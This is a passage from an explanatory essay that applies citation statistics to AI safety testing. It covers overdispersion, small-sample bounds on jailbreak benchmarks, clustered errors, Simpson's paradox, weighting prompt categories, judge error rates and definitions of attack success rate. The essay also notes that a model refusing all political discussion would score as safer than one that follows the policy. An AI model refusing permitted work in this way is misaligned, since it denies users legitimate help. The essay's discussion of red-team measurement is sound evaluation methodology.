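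Suppose that citations are contagious. All articles are identical when they appear, but at any moment an article's chance of another citation is proportional to *n* + 0.5, where *n* is the number it already has. Its first citation triples that chance, from 0.5 to 1.5 in relative terms, so early luck puts some articles far ahead. When the mean reaches 10, the counts have exactly the negative binomial distribution in the right-hand column of the table above, with a variance of 210 and 22% of articles uncited. *On a Contagious Distribution* (Rutherford, 1954) studies a similar scheme, in which the probability of success depends linearly on the number of past successes, and finds that the negative binomial can approximate it closely.

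Florian Eggenberger and George Pólya had described contagion in 1923 with an urn, in work on smallpox deaths in Switzerland. Imagine an urn with one red ball and nine white ones. Someone draws a ball, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. After *s* red balls in *n* draws, the chance that the next ball is red is

$$\frac{1+s}{10+n}$$

The previous section used the same expression to estimate the success probability of a prompt from a family with *a* = 1 and *b* = 9. A sequence of draws from the urn therefore has the same probabilities as a sequence of attempts on a prompt chosen at random from that family. Each red ball drawn from the urn raises the chance of drawing another, whereas each success with the prompt only gives the tester more reason to think that the chance was high all along. The tester cannot tell from the record of successes, however long, which explanation is correct.

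Feller's result limits the use of a skewed citation curve in the argument about judging articles by their journals. Waltman and Traag described two possible journals, one whose articles differ greatly in value and one whose articles are similar in value but differ in luck. Both could have the same curve. Dorta-González and Gómez-Déniz use both explanations in one paper, attributing overdispersion to hidden subpopulations and also describing citation as contagious once a paper has received its first citation. Separating the causes requires evidence that holds the article constant, such as the cases Larivière and Sugimoto discuss, in which identical papers appeared in two journals.

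Safety testers can rule out contagion more easily by sending every attempt in a new conversation to an unchanged model. An earlier success then cannot affect a later one, so any excess variation between prompts must come from differences in the prompts themselves. This reasoning fails when an attacker learns from previous attempts or when all the attempts share a conversation.

### The beta-binomial distribution

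For attempts on prompts, the binomial distribution takes the place of the Poisson. It gives the number of successes in *n* independent attempts that all have the same success probability. If each prompt has its own probability *p*, and these probabilities follow a beta distribution, the number of successes follows a beta-binomial distribution:

$$P(s) = \binom{n}{s}\frac{B(a+s,\;b+n-s)}{B(a,b)}$$

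*B* is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, apply this model to jailbreaks. With a mean success probability μ = *a*/(*a* + *b*), the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = n\mu(1-\mu)\left[1 + \frac{n-1}{a+b+1}\right]$$

The expression in square brackets is the overdispersion. For ten attempts per prompt in the family with *a* = 1 and *b* = 9, it raises the variance from 0.90 to 1.64. The next table compares the expected results for 1,000 prompts from this family with those for 1,000 prompts that all have a 10% chance of success.

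| | All prompts at 10% | Mean of 10%, *a* = 1 and *b* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Successes when each prompt gets one attempt | 100 | 100 |
| Prompts with no success in ten attempts | 349 | 474 |
| Prompts with five or more successes in ten attempts | 2 | 22 |

When *n* = 1, the expression in brackets equals 1 and the overdispersion disappears. The variance of a single attempt is always μ(1 − μ), however much the prompts differ, although it still has two parts:

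$$\mu(1-\mu) = \mathrm{E}[p(1-p)] + \mathrm{Var}(p)$$

E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is the variation within prompts, which exists because the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Var(*p*) is the variation between prompts. The three sets of 1,000 prompts from the first section all have a mean of 1.44%, so the two terms add up to the same total in each set, but the split between them differs greatly.

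| Prompt set | Total variance | Within prompts | Between prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 succeed 1.44% of the time | 0.0142 | 100% | 0% |
| Three groups, at 0.1%, 5% and 90% | 0.0142 | 43% | 57% |
| 16 succeed 90% of the time, the rest never | 0.0142 | 10% | 90% |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observed this trade-off when comparing language models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise came from models giving different answers to the same question, while at 0.2 most came from differences between questions. The total was similar at both settings. Wang measured only whether answers were correct, so the typical split could differ for safety tests, but the identity above holds for any score of 0 or 1.

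Testers also have to decide what counts as another attempt. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reworded each test item in several ways and ran each version once. Its variation within items therefore includes both the effect of wording and any randomness between runs, with no way to separate them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats items, wordings and repeated runs as separate sources of variance. Averaging over more items, wordings or runs reduces the variance from that source, but repeating runs does not remove the effect of using a single temperature or scoring method.

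### One attempt per prompt

Citation counts can reveal that articles have different rates, but a list of single attempts cannot reveal that prompts do. The proof is short. Suppose a tester draws *N* prompts independently from a population whose success probabilities have any distribution *f*(*p*) with mean μ. The tester tries each prompt once and records 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The probability of a 1 on any prompt is

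$$\Pr(X_i = 1) = \int_0^1 p\,f(p)\,dp = \mu$$

The distribution *f* affects this probability only through its mean. Since the prompts are independent, a particular list with *S* successes has probability

$$\mu^{S}(1-\mu)^{N-S}$$

This is also the probability of the same list if every prompt succeeds with probability μ. Any given list is therefore equally likely under every mixture with the same mean, so no statistical test on the list can distinguish between those mixtures. Adding more prompts improves the estimate of μ but gives no information about how the success probabilities vary.

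Citation data don't have this problem because each article has many chances to be cited, so its count can be 0, 3 or 900. If the database recorded only whether each article had been cited, it would have the same limitation as the prompt test. In the example with *m* = 10 and *k* = 0.5, 22% of articles are uncited. A journal in which every article had a Poisson rate of 1.52 would also have 22% uncited, so such a database could not distinguish the two journals, even though their means are 10 and 1.52 citations per article.

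Trying each prompt twice is enough to detect the differences. The probability that both attempts succeed is the mean of *p*², which equals μ² + Var(*p*). The expected number of prompts that succeed twice is 0.2 for the set in which all 1,000 prompts succeed 1.44% of the time, 8.3 for the set with three groups, and 13.0 for the set with only 16 working prompts. Two attempts reveal the variance of the success probabilities but not their full distribution, since many distributions share the same mean and variance. Each further attempt rules out more of these distributions.

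Rerunning a whole fixed test and keeping only the total scores can also help tell the two sets apart. The number of successes would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 3.8 for the uniform set and 2.5 for the three-group set. But estimating this variation from total scores takes many runs. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of one based on the separate answers to each question.

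Labels can partly replace repeated attempts. If the ten most dangerous prompts in the three-group set all belong to a category the tester has already labeled, one attempt on each will produce about nine successes, and the category will stand out. The proof still applies within each category, though. If single attempts in a category succeed 10% of the time, every prompt might work one time in ten, or one prompt in ten might always work and the others never.

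## Whether an average settles down as data accumulate

An impact factor that fails to describe the typical article can still be reliable, as long as it would barely change if the journal published more articles of the same kind. Some critics doubt that it is reliable even in this sense. They argue that citation counts are so uneven that a few exceptional papers can move the mean a long way, however much data one collects. Citation analysts debated this in 2011, and their dispute centered on one condition in a well-known theorem.

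### The 2011 dispute

In August 2011, Loet Leydesdorff announced a new paper on a mailing list for citation analysts, under the subject line *skewed citation distributions should not be averaged*. He called it "ill-advised" to use the mean of such distributions or any other measure of their centre, which would rule out the median too. Another member, David Pendlebury, replied with a passage from Wolfgang Glänzel's *Seven Myths in Bibliometrics* (2008), whose seventh myth was that analysts should not use averages.

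Glänzel relied on the central limit theorem. Suppose someone draws *n* values independently from a distribution with standard deviation σ (the square root of the variance) and calculates their mean. Another draw would give a slightly different mean. According to the theorem, if *n* is large, these means follow a bell-shaped normal distribution around the true mean, with standard deviation

$$\sigma_n = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

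An average can settle down even when the original distribution is highly skewed. In the previous section's example of a skewed journal, articles had a mean of 10 citations and a variance of 210. The mean of 100 such articles has a standard deviation of 1.4 citations, and the mean of 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.14.

Analysts can check whether a difference between two impact factors is larger than chance would produce. *Journal impact measures in bibliometric research* (Glänzel and Moed, 2002) did this for an ophthalmology journal with an official score of 0.532 and a recalculated score of 0.611. The recalculated score is 15% higher, but its standard deviation was 0.078. The two scores are therefore only about one standard deviation apart, and statisticians usually require 1.96 to call a difference significant.

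The theorem holds only if the variance is finite. The physicist Mark Newman (2011) replied on the list that citations may break this condition, because they seem to follow a power law. Under a power law, the share of papers with *x* citations is proportional to *x* to the power −α, where α is the exponent. The variance depends on the average of *x*², so it involves the integral

$$\int^{\infty} x^{2}\,x^{-\alpha}\,dx$$

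which is finite only if α is above 3. With a lower exponent, highly cited papers become rarer too slowly to offset the squares of their citation counts. Newman wrote that an analyst might then find a mean of 1 one year and 100 the next. (Glänzel and Moed give the condition as an exponent above 2, but they mean the same thing. They use the share of papers with more than *x* citations, whose exponent is lower by one.)

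Newman's example overstates the problem for exponents just below 3. If the exponent α is above 2, the true mean is finite and sample means still approach it, but more slowly. When α is 2.75, a sample four times as large reduces the typical error by a factor of 1.8, compared with 2 under the central limit theorem. When α is 2.1, the factor is only 1.13. If α is 2 or less, the sample mean never settles.

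Some of the participants were arguing about different things. Bensman (2011) sided with Leydesdorff because few articles have a citation count near the mean, which repeats the objection about typical articles. Glänzel (2011) answered that his claim was about how the mean varies from sample to sample, and that it required large data sets but not huge ones. Leydesdorff then asked how large the data sets had to be, since most impact factors are based on only 100 to 1,000 papers, and whether a journal's papers are a random sample. Editors choose the papers, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, whatever the exponent.

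### How heavy citation tails are

The best evidence on the exponent mostly supports Glänzel. Katz (2011) reported on the list that it sometimes fell to 2.7 or 2.8, but he warned that it was hard to tell whether the tails were power laws. Brzezinski (2015), in *Power laws in citation distributions*, tested this on 2.2 million articles in 27 fields, counting five years of citations to each. He rejected the power law in 13 fields. In the other 14, the exponents ranged from 3.24 to 4.69, so the variance would be finite. Even in those fields, the power law usually covered less than 1% of papers.

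In ten of the 13 fields where the power law failed, a lognormal distribution fitted better. A lognormal variable, whose logarithm follows a normal distribution, always has a finite variance. The Yule distribution also fitted well, but its far tail is close to a power law, so a good fit does not guarantee a finite variance. A finite variance remains in doubt only for computer science, because its fitted exponent was 2.78, although Brzezinski rejected the power law there too.

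*Impact Factors and the Central Limit Theorem* (Antonoyiannakis, 2018) found an exponent of 3.27, in Newman's terms, for the most cited physics papers of 2014 and 2015. Whatever the exponent, the real variance is always finite, because no paper can collect more citations in a year than there are papers to cite it, but it can be very large in practice. Katz found variances of 10 to 1,000 times the mean as exponents approached 3, and he thought this alone made comparisons of means questionable.

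### Small journals and single papers

Antonoyiannakis (2019), in *Impact Factor volatility to a single paper*, counted the 2017 citations of 3,088,511 papers in 11,639 journals. The mean was 2.92 citations per paper and the standard deviation was 8.12. Half of the journals had published fewer than 130 papers in the two years that count toward the impact factor. The mean of 130 papers picked at random from the whole set would have a standard deviation of 8.12/√130, or 0.71, so a mean between 1.5 and 4.3 would be unremarkable. For 13,000 papers, the standard deviation would be 0.07.

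Chance affects small journals' averages more, so small journals should appear at both the top and bottom of a ranking, while large journals stay near the overall mean. Schools show the same pattern. Small schools were common among both the best and the worst performers, and the Gates Foundation began to fund the breakup of large schools after people noticed how common small ones were among the best.

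Antonoyiannakis checked the prediction on 8,825 science journals ranked by their 2016 scores. He counted a journal as small if it had published at most 2,000 papers in two years. Small journals held all of the top 100 places and all of the bottom 1,315. The top 100 is weak evidence because about 99% of the journals were small, so even if rank had nothing to do with size, there would be a 31% chance of finding no larger journal there. The bottom 1,315 is much stronger evidence, because about 15 larger journals would be expected there by chance.

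Antonoyiannakis also reported that 98.1% of journals with more than 25 papers a year had scores within the range that chance allows. But he had used rough samples to estimate the standard deviation of citations at about 25. His full count a year later gave 8.12, so the range was about three times too wide. Small journals vary more by chance, but chance does not explain why the same famous journals lead the ranking every year. Antonoyiannakis also treats lasting deviations as a sign of real impact.

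The effect of one additional paper is simple to calculate. If a journal has *N* papers and an impact factor of *f*, a new paper with *c* citations changes the score by

$$\Delta f = \frac{c - f}{N+1}$$

A paper with 100 citations raises a score of 3 by 1.9 points in a journal with 50 papers, but by only 0.02 in a journal with 5,000. Antonoyiannakis found that the most cited paper had raised the score by more than 25% in 818 journals, 7% of those studied. Without its top paper, the *Journal of Statistical Software* would have fallen from 21.6 to 5.8. These figures describe the most influential paper in each journal, so they show the largest effect a single paper had rather than the usual one. Glänzel and Moed considered annual changes small enough for evaluators to use scores one or two years old.

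The best-known exception is *Acta Crystallographica Section A*. Yarkoni's *and the runner up is…* gives its impact factor for 2008 as 2.051. *New impact factors yield surprises*, in The Scientist, reported 49.926 for 2009, the second highest of any science journal and ahead of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. George Sheldrick had published an article in *Acta* on the history of SHELX, a set of programs crystallographers use to work out the structure of molecules. JUnQ, a journal about unexpected research results, counted 6,436 citations to that article and 28 to the next most cited.

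*SHELX makes an impact* (2010), by the journal's editors, explains the jump. Crystallographers had used the programs for decades and had cited them as unpublished software. More than 43,000 articles in the publisher's journals had mentioned them. Sheldrick's article gave crystallographers a paper to cite instead. The editors expected the score to return to between 2.0 and 2.5 once the article was too old to count. The central limit theorem could not have predicted the jump, because it assumes that every paper comes from the same distribution, and here crystallographers across the field had changed what they cited.

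### Rates between 0 and 1

Newman's objection does not apply to a rate such as attack success, because its variance cannot be infinite, however much the prompts differ. The variance of one attempt is *p*(1 − *p*) for a true rate *p*, which is at most 0.25, reached when *p* is one half. The standard deviation of a rate measured on *n* independent attempts is therefore at most 0.5/√*n*, which is 5 percentage points for 100 attempts and half a point for 10,000.

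A single prompt also cannot shift the rate as much as the SHELX article shifted its journal's impact factor. When the formula for an additional paper is applied to an additional attempt, *c* can only be 0 or 1, so the rate changes by at most 1/(*N* + 1). In a test of 520 prompts, that is less than 0.2 percentage points.

A change of that size still matters if the rate itself is tiny. Suppose a model fails once in 10,000 cases and a tester runs 10,000 independent cases. The chance of seeing no failures is

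$$(1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 0.37$$

There is also a 37% chance of seeing exactly one failure and a 26% chance of two or more, so the measured rate could easily be zero or twice the true value. For rare failures, the standard deviation of the measured rate, as a share of the true rate, is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. Measuring the rate to within 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, or a million cases at this rate.

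A test with no failures still sets an upper limit on the rate. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of *n* clean results would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the statistical rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 10,000 cases can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to eight public sets of harmful prompts. No failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench would put the limit at 0.57%, or one in 174. A model with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 would have a 59.4% chance of passing AdvBench without a failure and a 73.1% chance of passing the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets had 2,100. For a failure rate of one in 100, 299 prompts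 are enough, and seven of the eight sets have at least that many.

The usual formula for error bars fails on such results. It estimates the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the measured rate *p̂*, as √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). With no failures, this is zero, as if the true rate were known exactly. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They drew the true rates evenly between 0 and 1, so this figure hides how badly the formula does near zero. With a true rate of 1% and 100 questions, 37% of tests produce no failures, and the intervals contain the true rate only about 63% of the time.

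Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. With no failures in 100 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 3.7%. This is slightly wider than the range from the rule of three, because the Wilson interval allows for error in both directions.

### Many answers to a few prompts

All of these calculations assume independent cases, and answers to the same prompt are not independent if prompts differ in how often they work. Suppose a tester takes 100 answers to each of 100 prompts. The correlation ρ between answers to the same prompt is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts, which was 57% for the previous section's set of three groups. If ρ is 0.5, the variance of the measured rate is larger than for independent answers by a factor of

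$$1 + \rho(m-1) = 1 + 0.5 \times 99 = 50.5$$

where *m* is the number of answers per prompt. The 10,000 answers are worth only 10,000/50.5, or 198, independent ones. Leslie Kish developed this formula, the design effect, for surveys that interview several people in the same place. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values that language models express, applies it to model evaluation. The previous section's formula for the beta-binomial variance contains the same factor, with ρ equal to 1/(*a* + *b* + 1).

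With ρ at 0.5, no number of answers to the same 100 prompts can give more information than 200 independent answers. Ten answers per prompt already give as much as 182 independent ones. The next 9,000 answers add the equivalent of only 16 more, so the tester would learn much more from new prompts.

New prompts matter less if the tester wants to know only about those 100 prompts. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which the US standards agency released in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The right error bar depends on which of these the tester wants to measure. If the model fails on 20% of the 10,000 answers and ρ is 0.5, the standard errors are as follows.

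| What the error bar describes | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| New answers to the same 100 prompts | 0.28 |
| 10,000 answers wrongly treated as independent | 0.40 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 2.8 |

The common shortcut in the middle row slightly overstates the uncertainty for the fixed set and understates it by a factor of seven for new prompts. Leydesdorff's question about random samples also matters here, because attackers often write jailbreaks modelled on ones that have worked before, and such prompts are not a random sample of any population a user would recognise. In that case, the 2.8 points apply only to more prompts written in the same way.

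Different prompts can also be correlated, for instance when a test contains one request in ten languages or one jailbreak template with 50 different goals. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which add the correlations within each group to the usual formula. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34. On MGSM, which translates 250 mathematics problems into several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. The method needs a fair number of groups, and *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum. A safety test built from eight jailbreak templates falls far short of that, even if it contains thousands of prompts.

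Miller also advises testers to average the answers to each question before calculating the error, and to compare two models by their differences on each question. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so much of the variation between questions cancels. Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because reducing variation within questions can increase variation between them, a trade-off that Wang observed. In one of Miller's examples, a temperature of zero triples the variance between questions.

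Official guidance now recommends error bars, but mainly for ordinary benchmarks. A NIST draft on automated benchmark tests, open for comment until March 2026, recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, according to the trade news site ExecutiveGov. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, even automated tests of refusals, so it doesn't cover attack success rates. The formulas for error bars work as well for refusals as for mathematics problems, and they are easy to find. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing models, offers a collection of them and describes each as decades old.

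### Losses without a ceiling

A failure rate counts a $50 fraud and a $5 million fraud as one failure each. The expected loss per case is the failure rate multiplied by the mean loss per failure. Unlike the rate, which cannot exceed 1, the mean loss has no upper limit, so Newman's objection can apply to it in full. Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about probability, has argued on these grounds that success with yes-or-no forecasts is weak evidence about heavy-tailed payoffs.

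Suppose that losses follow a power law above some minimum. The next table shows how the exponent affects the mean loss.

| Exponent | Failures needed to halve the typical error | Share of expected losses from the worst 1% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 times as many | 5% |
| 2.75 | 5 times as many | 14% |
| 2.5 | 8 times as many | 22% |
| 2.1 | about 2,000 times as many | 66% |

With an exponent of 2.5 and a minimum loss of $1,000, the mean loss is $3,000 and the median is about $1,600. The worst 1% of failures cost more than $21,500 each. A record of 100 failures has a 37% chance of containing none of these, in which case its average would be about $2,400. A company that set aside money based on that average would be a fifth short and could not detect the shortfall from the record.

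Whether the harms from AI failures have such a tail depends on what the system can do. Estimating the exponent requires records of actual losses in a common unit, and an attack success rate doesn't measure losses. Even with data on 2.2 million articles, Brzezinski often could not tell a power law from a lognormal distribution. Any record of serious AI incidents is much smaller, so a confident estimate of the exponent should be doubted.

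Testers sometimes score the severity of an answer on a fixed scale, such as the seven-point scale in the study of vulnerable users described earlier. The average of these scores settles down quickly, but only because the scale has a top and a bottom. Advice that could injure one person and advice that could injure a thousand may both get the worst score.

Limiting the harm itself is more useful. If an AI agent can spend at most $500 per transaction, the direct loss from one transaction lies between $0 and $500, so its standard deviation cannot exceed $250. The average direct loss over 10,000 independent transactions then has a standard error of at most $2.50. Without a spending limit, 10,000 transactions might include none of the losses that matter most.

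## How the mix of prompts and contexts sets the average

A journal can raise its impact factor considerably by publishing more of the kinds of article that attract many citations, even if the citation rate for each kind stays the same. An AI safety rate can likewise change when a tester alters the share of difficult prompts, which can make the safer of two models look worse.

### Reviews, letters and research fields

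Review articles, which summarise earlier research, are the best-known case. Glänzel and Moed give citation rates for eight journals, and reviews averaged more citations than ordinary articles in all except *The Lancet*. In the chemistry journal *Angewandte Chemie*, reviews averaged 32.03 citations and ordinary articles 9.37. Reviews made up 7.5% of its citable papers, compared with 3.6% in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society*. With a 3.6% share, *Angewandte Chemie* would have averaged about 10.2 citations instead of 11.1.

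Citation rates also differ by field. Mathematics papers from 1996 averaged 1.46 citations by the end of 1998, while neuroscience papers averaged 4.54. If a journal published only these two kinds of papers, cited at these rates, and raised neuroscience from 20% to 40% of its papers, its mean would rise by 30%, from 2.08 to 2.69.

Citations to letters and editorials, which count only in the numerator, can matter even more than they did for *Nature*. For 1992, *The Lancet* had 7,959 citations to 957 articles, notes and reviews, a mean of 8.3. It had also printed nearly 7,000 letters, editorials and other items, whose 6,078 citations raised the score to 14.7 under the official formula. Dividing all the citations by all the items gives 1.8. A letter cited once raises the journal's official score, although it would lower a mean that counted letters as items.

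Even the ranking of two journals can depend on when the citation count ends. By the end of 1982, *The Lancet*'s items from 1980 had averaged 4.5 citations each, and the *American Sociological Review*'s had averaged 4.3. By the end of 1985, the sociology journal was ahead, 12.1 to 9.7. Medical research ages faster than sociology, and more than 60% of *The Lancet*'s items were letters.

Glänzel and Moed regard document type and subject as normal characteristics of citation rather than as disturbances. That is reasonable for a librarian who wants to know which journals readers will use, since readers do use reviews. It is less helpful to a committee comparing a mathematician with a neuroscientist, because the committee needs to separate the effect of the field from the effect of the work. Analysts have developed scores for this purpose that compare a journal with others in its field.

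### A safer model with a worse score

A composition effect is a change in an average caused by a change in the mix of subpopulations, with no change inside any of them. If *w* is a group's share of the cases and *r* is its failure rate, the overall rate is

$$r = \sum_g w_g\, r_g$$

A tester can change this sum by changing only the shares. Suppose one team tests model P on a set in which half the prompts are hard, while another tests model Q on a set in which a tenth are hard.

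| | Failures on easy prompts | Failures on hard prompts | Share of hard prompts | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 1% | 20% | 50% | 10.5% |
| Model Q | 2% | 30% | 10% | 4.8% |

P fails less often than Q on both easy and hard prompts, but its overall failure rate is more than twice as high. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can occur without an error in either test, and larger tests would just estimate the same misleading overall rates more precisely.

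Standardisation removes the reversal. The tester chooses one mix and applies it to both models' group rates.

| | Half the prompts hard | A tenth of the prompts hard |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | 10.5% | 2.9% |
| Model Q | 16.0% | 4.8% |

P now comes out ahead under either mix. It would do so under any shared mix, because the difference between the models is a weighted average of their differences within each group:

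$$r_P - r_Q = \sum_g w_g\,(r_{P,g} - r_{Q,g})$$

If every term in brackets is negative, so is the sum. The size of P's advantage still depends on the mix. It is 1.9 points when a tenth of the prompts are hard and 5.5 points when half are. For the same reason, the amount that the mix contributed to the original 5.7-point gap has no single value. Moving from the easier set to the harder one adds 7.6 points at P's failure rates and 11.2 at Q's.

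Standardising also makes the estimate less precise. If Q's team used 1,000 prompts, only 100 of them were hard. The standard error would then be about 0.6 percentage points for Q's raw rate of 4.8%, but 2.3 points for its standardised rate of 16%, because those 100 prompts now determine half of the result. If the team had tried no hard prompts, there would be no way to calculate its rate on them. The two teams must also mean the same thing by "hard", or the groups are not comparable.

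Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, warn against an unadjusted comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 because the two models answered different prompts. Annotators had written 1,250 prompts to cover four kinds of harm at several levels of severity. GPT-4 answered 289 of them and GPT-5.1 answered the other 961. When a prompt contained harmful sexual content, the answer did too in 24.9% of cases, while the figure for hate was 7.3%. A model that received more sexual prompts would therefore look worse. To compare models, the researchers gave six of them the same 600 public prompts.

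### Equal weight for prompts or for categories

Even when all models are tested on the same prompts, evaluators still have to decide how much each category of prompts counts. They usually give equal weight either to every prompt or to every category.

The difference can be large when categories are uneven. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) has 987 harmful questions built from Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia has far more usable material on some dangers than on others, so 304 of the questions concern explosives and only seven concern radiological weapons. The benchmark also has a balanced version of 346 questions, with at most 20 on any subject. If a model gave a dangerous answer to 50% of the questions on explosives and 10% of the rest, its failure rate would be 22.3% on the full set and 12.3% on the balanced one.

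Weighting every prompt equally gives the share of the set that the model failed. This is a natural choice if the prompts are a fair sample of what people ask, but the number of questions on explosives in this set reflects what Wikipedia editors have written about. Weighting every category equally shows how the model does across the subjects if each matters as much as any other. This keeps large categories from dominating the average, but it makes the result depend heavily on a few prompts. If all 20 subjects in the full set counted equally, one question about radiological weapons would have as much weight as 43 about explosives.

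An average that gives each category equal weight also depends on how the researchers drew the categories. The set divides weapons of mass harm into chemical, biological, radiological and explosive, so these four categories together would get a fifth of the weight. If the researchers had combined them into one category, it would get one seventeenth.

A company cannot use either choice to estimate how often its users will encounter a failure. To estimate that, or the harm done in real use, it has to take the weights from a record of what users ask. A public agency worried about explosives might reasonably give them most of the weight even if hardly anyone asks about them, because one good answer could do so much harm. The weights then reflect how much each failure matters, and the result is no longer a frequency.

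Large categories of easy prompts can also hide a serious decline. Anthropic's single-message average for Claude Fable 5.1 covers 16 policy areas. If each area has equal weight, a 16-point fall in one lowers the average by just one point. The published average of 94.67% and the three area scores given earlier imply that the other 13 areas averaged 93.8%, but don't show how far apart those 13 scores were.

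### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues explain in general terms why these choices matter. They treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that the tester has to define in advance:

$$\alpha = \Pr_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\,s(L(P);P) = 1\,\right]$$

Here *L* is the model, and 𝒟 is the distribution of attack goals from which the prompts *P* come. The success criterion *s* equals 1 if an answer really is the kind of behaviour the tester wants to prevent. The tester must also state the conditions of the attack, such as the number of attempts allowed. Tests that differ in any of these respects estimate different probabilities.

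Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a medical trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years and 40% of patients on the old one are alive after three, we couldn't conclude from those figures that the new drug is better, however many patients were in the trial. They argue that published comparisons of jailbreaks often have the same fault, which is hard to detect because many papers define the rate ambiguously and omit its calculation from their released code.

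Election questions show how much the result can depend on the definition. *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 99.8% of 600 election-related prompts in tests of misuse prevention. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, asked the same model ordinary voters' questions about registration, identification and postal voting, and found that only 64% of its English answers were accurate and complete. Both figures can be correct, because a model can refuse to help with election fraud and still leave out a registration deadline.

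Even when the questions stay the same, the failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a test that the company Forum AI ran on four chatbots. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

### Prompts that break no policy

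A test set can also contain prompts that do not belong in 𝒟. The 160 prompts described in the first section, ten for each of 16 kinds of policy violation, came from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. Compliance rates of up to 94% without any jailbreak may mean that the models were very unsafe or that many of the prompts were harmless.

Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts on political activities with the OpenAI usage policy of the time. They judged that complying with one prompt would clearly break the policy, complying with seven might break it, and complying with the other two clearly would not. One of the last two asked for policy proposals that a candidate could use in a campaign. Many of the seven borderline prompts asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, such as write campaign emails for different demographic groups, but left out the details it would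 need to do so. The earlier study reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as evidence that the models ignored OpenAI's ban.

Suppose a model follows the policy perfectly and the judge counts every helpful answer as a successful attack. On these ten prompts, its attack success rate would be 20% if the policy forbids all the borderline requests and 90% if it allows them. A model that refused to discuss politics would score 0% and look much safer. In the sample answers that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed, Llama 3 refused the one prompt that clearly broke the policy.

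This detailed check covers only ten of the 160 prompts, so it does not give the share of harmless prompts in the whole set, but it casts serious doubt on comparisons between categories. Chouldechova and colleagues add that nobody has matched the categories for difficulty, so the prompts on adult content may be a much easier test than those on hate speech. A higher rate in one category may therefore reflect its prompts rather than a particular weakness of the model.

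### Judges that err more on some subjects

The judge can also create a composition effect. As the first section explained, the rate measured by an imperfect judge depends on its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). If these differ between subjects, the measured rate will change with the mix of subjects even when the true rate is the same for every subject.

Suppose a model fails on 5% of prompts about weapons and 5% of prompts about mental health. The judge catches 90% of the failures on both subjects, but it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers about weapons and 10% of harmless answers about mental health. The measured failure rates are then 5.5% for weapons and 14% for mental health. If the share of mental health prompts rises from 20% to 60%, the overall measured rate rises from 7.2% to 10.6%, although the model still fails on 5% of prompts.

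A tester who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For mental health, this gives (14% − 10%) / (90% − 10%), or 5%. The correction works only if the tester has measured the error rates separately for each subject, which requires people to read and label a sample of answers from each.

Hu and colleagues compared human labels with those of AI graders in this way. On the models' answers, a GPT-5 grader caught 48% of the harmful labels that people had given, and only 23% of the labels it flagged were correct, so it reported about twice as much harm as the annotators did. Answers about violence produced the most false alarms, and sexual content produced the most misses. Nearly half of all the errors involved answers that discussed a harmful subject to explain or teach it.

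### One figure for many models, subjects and languages

Published averages often combine models as well as subjects. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested 20 commercial models on ten kinds of policy violation, with 20 to 25 usable prompts for each kind. The mean of the 200 safety scores was 73.2% and the median was 82.2%. The mean is lower because a few subjects have very low scores. The models averaged 24.3% on privacy and impersonation, compared with 95.7% on misinformation.

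| Subject | Mean safety score | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 77.3% | 100% |
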